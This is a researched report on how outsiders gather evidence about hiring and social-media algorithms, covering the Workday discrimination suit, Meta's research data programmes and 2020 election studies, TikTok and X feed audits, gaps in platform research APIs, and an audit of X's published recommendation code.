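People who sue a company in a US court can demand evidence from it before trial, in a stage called discovery. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was rejected every time, once at about 1:30 in the morning, according to Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*. Mobley and the applicants who later joined him allege that Workday's tools screen out people at higher rates based on race, age and disability, and have since added sex, even if nobody intended it. One claim is that the software uses gaps in employment history as a stand-in for illness or disability.

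Workday replies that its tools consider only qualifications and that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the others proceed because Workday could plausibly be acting as the employers' agent. Workday could therefore be held liable, although Local Law 144 places no duty on vendors. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that a presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop enforcing civil rights laws on the basis of unintended effects. Private suits therefore matter more than they did.

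In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join, and ordered the two sides to exchange the information needed to work out whom to notify. This exchange did not give anyone a copy of the tools to test. Under one notice plan proposed to the court, the names of people who joined would go to the employers they had applied to, so that those employers could supply records of how the software had rated them.

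The applicants' lawyers have to gather the remaining evidence. In January 2026, days before their request for class status was due, they asked for six more months. The court observed that they appeared to have done little to complete the necessary discovery. Evidence exchanged between the parties becomes public only if it appears in an open filing or at a hearing.

The applicants made their request in September 2026. They argue that Workday applies the same screening logic for all its customers, so the court can decide once whether it discriminates, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute: one compares a CV with a job posting,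 another rates how well an application fits, and the third, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters. New York City would probably not require an audit of Fetch when it searches for people who have not applied for the job.

Workday says that two different companies built the features using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If so, an audit that pools its customers' data would also reveal little about any one employer. Workday also says most customers never used the CV-matching feature, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective*. Lin will hear arguments on class status in March 2027. If she refuses it, applicants would have to pursue most of their claims individually, which they say is unrealistic because of the case's cost and complexity.

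## Facebook: access that the company grants and can withdraw

Derek Mobley's lawyers can ask a court to make Workday produce evidence, but researchers who study a social media company usually have no lawsuit and depend on what the company agrees to share. Facebook has given outsiders a large dataset on links, a tool for following public posts, and a role in experiments on its users. Its parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, set the terms each time and could end the arrangement when it chose.

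### A dataset that left out half of US users

Facebook launched Social Science One with academics in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. The project gave approved researchers a dataset of about 10 trillion cells covering every link that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. The dataset includes the number of views, clicks, shares, comments and reactions for each link, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning.

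In September 2021, after researchers had worked with the data for two years, Facebook admitted a serious error. The US figures covered only the roughly half of its US users who engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to infer their leanings, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had found the problem by comparing the dataset with a report on widely viewed content that Facebook published that August. Engadget reported that Facebook blamed a technical error and told researchers the figures for other countries were sound.

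Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured the damage to one study in an *Addendum to* a research note they had published weeks before the error came to light. The note had estimated how many of the clicks on Facebook links went to fake news, and compared the dataset with a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen. The estimates for December 2018 were:

| Data | Share of clicks that went to fake news |
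|---|---|
| Nielsen panel, all links | 2.5% |
| Nielsen panel, only links with at least 100 public shares | 7% |
| Facebook dataset, with the error | 10% |
| Facebook dataset, corrected | 7% |

Most of the exaggeration came from the 100-share threshold, because people share fake news publicly more often than other links. Facebook had disclosed the threshold, so the researchers could apply it to the Nielsen panel and see its effect. The dataset still gave a higher figure than the panel, 10% against 7%, and they could not tell why. One possibility was that the two sources had different mixes of phone and computer users. The gap disappeared once the data were corrected.

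The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is evidence that the company had not skewed the figures in its own favour. But nothing in the dataset showed that half the users were missing, and Giglietto needed a second set of figures from the company to notice.

### The Ad Observatory loses its accounts

The Ad Observatory at New York University collected its data from volunteers instead of from Facebook. The volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the ads Facebook and YouTube showed them. The extension recorded only what was inside the ad's frame, not comments or other details about users, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*. Laura Edelson, the project's lead researcher, said the team had found misinformation in political ads and systematic flaws in the Ad Library, Facebook's public archive of ads.

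On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, her colleague Damon McCoy and a lead engineer on the project. It also cut off the team's access to its archive of political ads, although the extension was still sending in data, as Fortune (2021) reported. Facebook said it had acted "to stop unauthorized scraping and protect people's privacy" in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The order, a 2012 settlement, required the company to protect users' privacy better.

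The FTC rejected this explanation two days later. Samuel Levine, acting director of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement does not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He also hoped that the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". By then a Facebook spokesman had told Wired that the settlement was not the reason for disabling the accounts. He said the settlement required Facebook to have a privacy programme, and the researchers had broken that programme's rules, according to Reuters' *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research*.

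Facebook's stated reason thus changed from an order that bound the company to rules it had written itself. Facebook maintained that it was protecting other users. A letter to the company published on a U.S. Senate website (2021) asked what evidence it had that the project exposed the personal information of people who had not consented. Levine's letter did not restore the accounts because, as he noted, the FTC does not resolve individual disputes between Facebook and third parties. The volunteers' consent was enough to collect the ads, but the team also needed Facebook accounts and the ad archive, and Facebook controlled both.

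### From CrowdTangle to the Meta Content Library

CrowdTangle was a Meta tool that counted the likes, comments, shares and reactions on public posts. Journalists, academics and election observers used it to see what was spreading. In 2021 Meta broke up the team that supported it and stopped admitting new users, according to Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024). In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close the tool, and it did so on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. Researchers and journalists had pleaded with Meta to wait, as Ortutay (2024) reports in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*.

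Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes an interface that lets researchers query the data with code. The library covers Facebook pages, groups, events and public profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers, as well as Instagram business and creator accounts. Applicants must belong to an academic institution or another non-profit body with "scientific or public interest research as a primary purpose or core activity", as quoted in The Washington Times (2024).

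This rule excludes most newspapers. Meta suggested that they use its own business tools and paid services such as NewsWhip, according to Nieman Lab. Fact-checking organisations that work with Meta already had access to the Library. A reporter at a commercial newspaper who had used CrowdTangle to trace a false claim would have to pay another company or find an academic partner.

Researchers who qualify also face limits. Quartz's *Facebook is killing a data tool that helps researchers monitor Facebook* reports that Rebekah Tromble, a George Washington University researcher who worked on Meta's election studies, said the Library restricted search results and did not let users download data from public posts by elected officials. She thought it could become a more powerful tool for social science. Meta was still adding features at the time, including public comments. Meta describes the Library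 as a way to meet new regulatory requirements, but the European Commission has since used the DSA to challenge Meta's terms of access for researchers.

### The 2020 election studies: who did what

In August 2020 Facebook (2020) announced a joint project with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes and behaviour during that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who both chaired Social Science One committees, led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers. The two sides divided the work as follows.

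| | Academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Took no pay from Meta | Paid for the study |
| Design | Had the final say over plans, which they registered in advance | Advised, and could refuse on legal or privacy grounds |
| Data | Saw data stripped of identifying details, or totals | Held the raw data |
| Analysis | Chose the methods and checked the code | Ran analyses on the raw data |
| Papers | Lead authors had the final say over the text | Commented, but could not block results |

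The academics could ask Meta's researchers to run an analysis and share their screen, but they could not load the raw data on their own computers. Social Science One presented this as a privacy safeguard, since only Facebook employees would handle private data, and only when essential. Meta usually lets academics see raw data if they become temporary employees, but the team declined because it wanted no financial tie to the company.

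### Replacing the ranked feed

An experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues, published in *Science* in July 2023, tested whether Facebook's ranking system polarises its users. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the design. In August 2020, Meta placed invitations at the top of US adults' Facebook and Instagram feeds. Volunteers agreed to share their activity on the platform and answer up to five surveys. About 40,000 people took part, according to ABS-CBN News.

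From 24 September to 23 December, one group saw posts newest first, while the control group kept the ranked feed. Because users were assigned to the groups at random, any consistent difference between the groups should come from the change of feed.

The change led the chronological group to spend far less time on both platforms and to shift some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and content from the opposing side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

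The two groups did not differ significantly in how polarised they were, how much they knew about the news or whether they voted. The experiment measured affective polarisation, or dislike of the other party's supporters, by asking people how warmly they felt towards each side on a scale of 0 to 100. Cunningham (2023) points out that this experiment and two related ones all found effects below 0.03 standard deviations, which is less than 0.6 points if people's scores typically vary by 20 points around the average.

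Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short to change attitudes. Cunningham notes that most of the surveys came even earlier, after about six weeks on average. The chronological group's friends also still had ranked feeds, so ranking influenced which posts those friends saw and shared. And because the chronological group used Facebook much less, the experiment tested the combined effect of a different post order and less Facebook use.

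### The emergency changes of November 2020

Guess and colleagues found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

During the experiment, however, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to the ranked feed, some of which reduced the spread of voter-fraud claims after the election. The paper did not mention them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), a letter published in *Science* that September, used the Social Science One dataset to count views of news from trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets over the year around the experiment. From election day, 3 November 2020, until 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than before.

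A rough calculation gives an idea of what this could mean for the result. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, which puts the ranked feed's average at 59.1. The emergency period covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% on those days and left the chronological feed alone, then the normal share *r* satisfies

*r* × (40 + 0.76 × 51) ÷ 91 = 59.1

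which gives *r* ≈ 68. The ranked feed would normally show about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. On these assumptions the emergency changes account for a meaningful part of the gap, but the ranked feed still comes out ahead.

The real figure could be higher or lower. The two studies define untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues relied on ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports of misinformation against them. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

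Outsiders cannot settle the question because they do not know what most of the changes did, or when. The press reported in October 2020 that Facebook had emergency plans. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes the 12 changes listed in a leaked memo that he helped to write for the congressional committee on the attack on the US Capitol. One reduced a post's reach according to how likely Facebook's software judged it to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely would lose 60% of its reach. Another pushed down posts with keywords about voter fraud until 30 November, and again after the attack on 6 January. Others pushed down publishers that scored badly on Facebook's internal measure of news quality.

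Meta withdrew several of these measures by early December, but the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured lasted until March. The timing of the 12 known measures therefore does not closely match the drop, though the timing of the other 51 might. Meta gave the committee the full list with dates, but the committee did not publish it.

According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and replied that they had warned the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had also noted that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This is a fair defence of how they worded their conclusions, but it does not tell readers how much the feed they tested differed from Facebook's normal one. In an editorial alongside the letter, *Science* accepted that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's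 *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The same doubt applies to the finding on polarisation. If the normal ranked feed stirs up more hostility than the emergency version did, the experiment could have missed the difference. Bagchi and colleagues raise this only as a possibility. The two related experiments do not rule it out, because they ran in the same months.

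### "Independence by permission"

The project appointed Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as an independent observer. He sat in on 350 online meetings and spent more than 500 hours observing the teams. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". Some platforms have told Pierri and colleagues that they prefer this arrangement.

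Wagner explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, Meta had refused a request from the academics on a paper for data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have done it, because another team on the project was using a different type of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding. He did see Meta's staff offer suggestions freely on questions of method.

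Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to show large effects. The academics had good reasons of their own to agree, because the experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most likely to get into a leading journal. As a result, the first headlines in July 2023 largely cleared Facebook.

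Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Both *Science* and Wagner thought he had gone beyond the findings. Wagner added that no serious researcher had argued that social media was the only cause. Stroud and Tucker had stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out, and the academics hired their own press team. Meta maintained in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

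### What only Meta could make possible

The partnership produced evidence that outsiders could not have gathered. Researchers without a platform's permission can rearrange what volunteers see in a browser, but they cannot measure what everyone else sees. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Meta's logs to cover all active adult US users, 231 million of whom used Facebook each month. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from the opposing side. Only about a fifth got more than 75% from like-minded sources.

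Meta then reduced the ranking of like-minded sources for half of 23,377 volunteers, which cut those sources' share of their feeds from 53.7% to 36.2%. Their attitudes did not measurably change, and the study was large enough to rule out shifts of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Another experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads for some of its roughly 62,000 participants for six weeks before the election, with no detectable effects on knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Munger, a political scientist and critic of the project, calls work on this scale "essentially impossible" without a platform's help.

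Meta still decided which questions the academics could ask. They could switch off existing features or change how the feed ordered posts, but Meta rejected their proposals for new features that might reduce polarisation. It also limited the project to one country. Meta would not release the number of minutes people spent on its apps, which it treats as sensitive business information, so the advertising study could report only how each person's use compared with the average. Other researchers can apply to an archive at the University of Michigan for the project's data, with identifying details removed, but only to study elections or check the published findings.

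Researchers also depend on Meta to repeat the work. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, his notes on a later essay by Munger, Giglietto reports the argument that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies. Meta did not set up a partnership for the 2024 election. By September 2024 it had not updated the link dataset since 2022, so nobody could use the dataset to check the ranked feed in that campaign, as Bagchi and colleagues had done for 2020.

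## TikTok and X feeds studied from outside

Without a partnership like Meta's, researchers studying what feeds showed US voters in 2024 had to work from outside. Some ran test accounts. Others recruited real users, who handed over their viewing histories or let software reorder their feeds. Researchers have also examined the research interfaces that platforms provide, which let approved researchers query a company's data by program, and the source code that X (formerly Twitter) has released.

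### Test accounts on TikTok

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, tested whether TikTok's For You feed treated Democrats and Republicans alike. *Nature* published the final version in May 2026. Every week from late April to early November 2024, the team set up 21 new accounts on Samsung phones, which reported false locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account ran for a week:

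1. On the first day, the phone played up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, to teach the ranking system the account's politics. Three accounts a week skipped this step and served as a neutral group.
2. For the next six days, the phone watched whatever the feed served. It paused for an hour after every ten videos so that TikTok would not identify it as a bot.
3. Three language models read each video's transcript and voted on whether it was political and which party it supported or attacked.
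4. The researchers paired each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and compared the same number of videos from both.

The accounts received more than 280,000 recommended videos. According to the team's own account of the published study, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats. The skew was larger than any of the team's 48 statistical models predicted on the assumption that likes, comments, shares and follower counts drove the recommendations.

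The two sets of accounts started out slightly differently, however. The researchers matched the channels used on the first day by followers and likes, but the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. A ranking system might treat someone who watches politicians' official clips differently from someone who watches influencers, regardless of party. The team acknowledges this imbalance and says it cannot tell whether the skew came from TikTok's design, the videos available on the app, or both.

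The researchers kept only 323 of 567 runs because TikTok shut down some accounts as bots and some phones lost their connection. Only about a quarter of the recommended videos had transcripts, so the models could not label the rest. The researchers found a similar partisan mix in a large sample of videos without transcripts, which makes it less likely that the missing transcripts produced the result.

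The typical error with this method is to treat a script's feed as a person's feed. These phones played everything, while people skip, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that watching shaped the feed more than any other action. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertising TikTok shows to minors, notes that its simulated teenagers each had a single interest, while real teenagers have several overlapping ones. New accounts may also get different recommendations from accounts that are years old, and Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts were only a week old when the study ended.

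*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to copy a test account after its first run, so that several accounts with the same history can each try a different feed-control setting. This makes the comparison between settings cleaner, but the shared history still comes from a script.

Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 TikTok users in the United States to see whether their result matched people's experience. Republicans were more likely to report seeing positive content about their own side, but Democrats did not report the same about theirs. The survey supports the direction of the skew, but people's memories of a feed are too vague to confirm its size.

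### Real users' histories and reordered feeds

European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can then pass on to researchers, a practice known as data donation. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 survey respondents to request their TikTok data in the app and upload it to a website, which removed private messages and IP addresses. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those went no further, most likely because of privacy worries. That left at most 227 donors, or one in seven of those invited.

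A data file donated by a user records what a real person watched, which no test account can do. But TikTok's file covers only the last 180 days and gives a link and a time for each video, so researchers have to look up what the video showed and who posted it. Finding out what would have happened if the feed had been different requires an experiment.

CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that experiments on social media feeds usually need the platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did without that cooperation by asking X users to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds.

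The method needed no permission from X because the extension reordered posts in the browsers of people who had agreed to it. X's servers send a list of posts to the user's computer, and the extension intercepted that list before the browser displayed it, without changing anything on X's servers. A company can still punish researchers who work this way. Facebook disabled the accounts of the people who made Ad Observer, which also ran in volunteers' browsers.

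The extension sent each list to the researchers' server, where a language model picked out the political posts and checked them for eight kinds of partisan hostility or disregard for democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices or for political violence. A post that showed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then sent back the list in a new order. This process added about three seconds when a user first opened the feed.

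The researchers ran two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the treated group's feeds, taking them from other participants' feeds because the researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts. Both experiments had a control group whose feeds stayed in X's order. Each person took part for ten days, and the reordering began after the third day.

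Before and after, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100. The changes, compared with the control groups, were:

| Treated group's feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 91.2% lower | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | 23.1% higher | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

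Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. The confidence intervals range from almost zero to nearly twice the estimates. The two experiments support each other because they moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling a feed with fewer hostile posts, but not in the survey at the end, so those effects probably faded quickly.

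The feed experiment run with Meta in 2020 replaced the whole ranking with a chronological order and found no significant change in polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues instead changed the position of one kind of post, which made up about 10.6% of the feed. Their result suggests that the content of a feed can matter even if a general change of order does not.

The main weakness of volunteer studies is that people who take part differ from those who don't. Of the 5,626 people who began screening for the X experiment, 1,256 (22%) finished the study. Many dropped out because the study's browser extension required Chrome or Edge on a desktop computer. The researchers also excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, and recruited only Democrats and Republicans. Random assignment still makes the comparison between treated and control groups fair, and the researchers found no sign that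 people had left one group more than another. But the result may not hold for people who use X on a phone or see little politics there.

Longer studies lose more people. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built an extension for Facebook, X and Reddit that can reorder a feed and add posts to it. Of the 17,095 people who installed it in the summer of 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it on 10 January.

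Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) needed no special software because X already lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They studied what happened when people switched from one feed to the other. This method also needed no cooperation from X, but it can compare only the two feeds X provides, while an extension can test a ranking X has never offered.

### What research interfaces leave out

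Researchers often use a platform's research interface to look up the content of videos whose links people have donated. TikTok opened its interface to researchers in Europe in July 2023, shortly before the DSA's rules on public data took effect. Meta's equivalent is the Meta Content Library.

Researchers cannot tell from an interface's output alone what data is missing. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports that requests for 72,000 videos returned at most 65% of them. According to TikTok's documentation, private and deleted videos can cause such shortfalls, but the researchers had no separate list of videos to test that explanation against.

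A proper check of a platform's data interface starts with a list of posts that users are known to have seen. Researchers request each post through the interface and visit the public pages of any that are missing, to see whether they still exist. They can then compare the details the interface supplies with those the platform sends to an ordinary user's device.

In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) requested data from the interface on about 260,000 videos from donated viewing histories. At first it returned nothing for 70,239 of them, or 27%. The researchers then scraped TikTok's public pages for the missing videos, a practice whose legality is disputed, and found that about 36% of the missing videos were deleted or private.

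Another cause was a fault in the interface. The researchers had requested videos in batches of 100, the maximum size. If a batch included a video that was no longer public, the interface sometimes left out others in the batch that were still public. The researchers recovered about 18% of the missing videos by forming new batches and requesting videos one at a time. The remaining 46%, about one in eight of all the donated videos, were public but unavailable through the interface.

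Some of these fell under restrictions that TikTok discloses, such as the exclusion of videos from Canada. Others did not:

- Almost 10,000 were advertisements.
- Some were TikTok's own announcements, including one in which its chief executive responded to the US bill to ban the app. It had more than 30 million views.
- The interface returned nothing from 73 accounts that did not list Canada as their region, though some of their owners turned out to be Canadian.

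The researchers sent TikTok examples, but the company had not publicly explained the gaps when they published. They ran a second test without donors. Each day for a week in May 2025, they took the creators from the first 100 videos of the German For You feed and requested ten older videos from each creator. The interface returned all ten for 69.3% of the 339 creators and none for 1.5%, including the newspaper The Sun, which has 30 million followers.

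Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, collected recommended posts with one test account on Instagram during the 2024 US campaign and one on TikTok before the German election of February 2025. They saved more than 4,000 posts in total, along with everything the platforms sent to the browser. They report that a vetted researcher could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts through the platforms' research interfaces. For those posts, the interfaces supplied 17% of the data fields that the browser received from TikTok and 42% of those it received from Instagram.

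These figures need some care. The Instagram figure depends on the Content Library's minimum of 25,000 followers, which Meta has since lowered twice. The researchers calculated how many of the posts each version of the rule would exclude:

| Smallest account included | Period | Posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 followers | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 followers | November 2024 to November 2025 | 11.45% |
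| 100 followers | Since November 2025 | 2.47% |

The 50% figure corresponds to the oldest rule. The current rule would leave out very few of these posts, although other gaps remain, such as age-restricted content. The comparison of data fields is also limited. The Instagram figure (100 of 236 fields) comes from a single post, and the TikTok figure (32 of 186) comes from an earlier audit in July 2023. Many fields are probably of no interest to researchers, but the names of some fields missing from Instagram's interface suggest that they record AI-generated content or limits on sharing. Researchers would need these fields to study how the platform handles harmful posts.

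On TikTok, much of the gap probably comes from deletion. By 4 March 2025 only 76.66% of the posts were still online, close to the 75% that the researchers could retrieve. Bekavac and Mayer still count deleted posts as a loss, because users had seen them, and some had been played more than a million times. Political posts disappeared faster than others, with 53.57% still online on that date compared with 79.15% of the rest. The researchers could not tell how many of the missing posts TikTok had removed and how many their creators had deleted.

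The faster loss of political posts also shows a weakness of the method, because the overall percentage depends on what the test accounts watch. Both accounts followed election content. An account that watched cooking videos would probably have lost fewer posts, and the 75% would have been higher. Bekavac and Mayer argue that a test account need not behave like a person here, because they only wanted to see whether the interface returned the posts the account received. That holds for each post but not for the overall percentage. The other common mistake is to assume that the platform is withholding every missing post. If Entrena-Serrano and colleagues had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported a gap of 27% instead of about 12%.

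Even a complete interface would limit some kinds of research. TikTok's video search can take 48 hours to include a new video, and its view counts can be up to ten days out of date, so researchers cannot follow a rumour as it spreads. TikTok also requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available, so they would have to erase a false claim about an election once its author had deleted it. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week and up to 500,000 comments, but one post in the Instagram feed had more than three million comments.

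### Reading X's published code

X published much of the code for its recommendation system in March 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. But a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had read source code directly, and that audit concerned news apps.

The same two researchers published an audit of the X code in November 2026 (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). The code has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish, so they began with the part that assembles the For You timeline and worked backwards, following each decision to the code and data that produced it. They ignored code that the current timeline never calls. When they reached something X had not published, they recorded a dead end. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help search the code and checked every claim against the code themselves.

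They sorted the components into four groups by how much an outsider can learn about them. In the first, the published code contains both the rules and the numbers. In the second, the rule is visible, but X sets the numbers elsewhere. In the third, the code shows only a request to an outside service and the expected response. In the fourth, the code only names the component.

One of their examples follows a reply written by someone with a paid blue badge and considered for a user who does not follow that person. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for each timeline and drops any older than 48 hours. It adds information about the rest, including whether the author has a badge. A ranking model called Navi then predicts the probability that the user will like the post, answer it, repost it or respond in other ways, 15 in all. The system multiplies each probability by a number that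 X has chosen and adds up the results:

score = (multiplier for likes × probability of a like) + (multiplier for replies × probability of a reply) + …

It then reduces the score twice, once because the post is a reply and once because the user does not follow its author. By default, each reduction multiplies the score by 0.75, leaving 56.25% of the original. Finally, if X has turned them on, filters remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

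X's published code shows how the system calculates a score, but not the multipliers X uses. All 30 published multipliers are set to zero, and X replaces them with other values on its live service. Those values can reverse the ranking of two posts. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, the first post scores higher, 0.11 to 0.07. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as a file accompanying the 2023 release indicated, the second scores higher, 0.85 to 0.37.

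Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in code that the timeline uses. The most important concern the following parts of the system:

| Part of the system | What the code shows | What X has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | Which responses it predicts | The model, its learned weights and the live multipliers |
| Paid badge | The model receives it as an input | Whether it raises or lowers a post's score |
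| Grok's labels | Which filters use them | Grok's instructions, the definitions of labels such as "spam", and whether the filters are on |
| "Evergreen" posts | Extra ways for the system to find selected posts, which must still pass the 48-hour limit to be ranked | Who or what selects them, and whether these routes are on |

To recreate a timeline, an auditor would need the live settings, the ranking model that calculates the probabilities, and the data that model uses, such as X's scores for how closely a post matches a user's interests. Grok is a language model and may label the same post differently the second time, so the auditor would need the label X stores from Grok for each post as well as the model.

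Readers of published code can easily mistake unused features for active ones. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of badge holders' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 release, these boosts are either gone or in code that the timeline no longer uses. Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in old code left in the release. If they hadn't checked which code the timeline calls, they would have reported some of these as dead ends in the live system.

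The opposite mistake is also possible, since code that looks harmless may feed a system outside the release. One of Grok's labels records a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for measurement, and nothing in the published ranking code uses it. But the system can log how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts it has shown to each user. This logging is off by default, and outsiders cannot see whether it has been turned on or what X does with the counts.

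Outside researchers cannot confirm that X runs the code it has published. Elon Musk said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has had only two substantive updates since its first release. In January 2026 X published a rewritten version separately. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it because they had already begun their study and X's help pages still referred to the older version. Their findings may therefore not describe the feed X's users see today.

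### Checking one method against another

Researchers who use only the data a platform supplies cannot tell what the platform has left out or got wrong. They can find out by comparing the data with evidence collected separately, and they can check the explanations that platforms give users in the same way. TikTok, for example, can tell users why they are seeing a video. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that found the explanation "You commented on similar videos" on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented. The researchers knew the explanation was false because they controlled everything the accounts had done.

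Auditors also need to check their test accounts, and the data that a platform holds about them can help. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, researchers requested the data on their own accounts, as any user in Europe can. The data suggested that in some set-ups the ranking system had ignored actions such as likes. Without that check, an auditor might conclude that likes have little effect on the feed, when TikTok had not counted the likes from those accounts.

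Test accounts can preserve videos that later disappear from the platform. A donated history contains only a link, which stops working once the video is gone, and a research interface drops the video as well. A test account that saves each post when the platform serves it keeps a copy, but only of the posts served to that one simulated user.

Researchers can test whether a platform's feed matches its published code. According to X's code, for example, no post older than 48 hours should reach the main ranking. Test accounts or a browser extension could record the age of every post in the For You feed, excluding advertisements and the video carousel, which may follow other rules. If older posts kept appearing, either X's live system would differ from the published code or the posts would be reaching the feed by a route the code does not show.

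Code can also suggest where an observed skew comes from. A test-account study of the 2024 US election found that new accounts on X had right-leaning default timelines. Bekavac and Mayer's audit identifies several possible sources of such a skew, including the choice of candidate posts, the multipliers and the paid badge. These causes would be hard to separate by observing feeds, because people who pay for a badge may also write different posts or have more followers. Researchers could measure the effect of the badge alone only if X scored the same posts with and without it and shared both sets of scores.

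## X and the European right to public data

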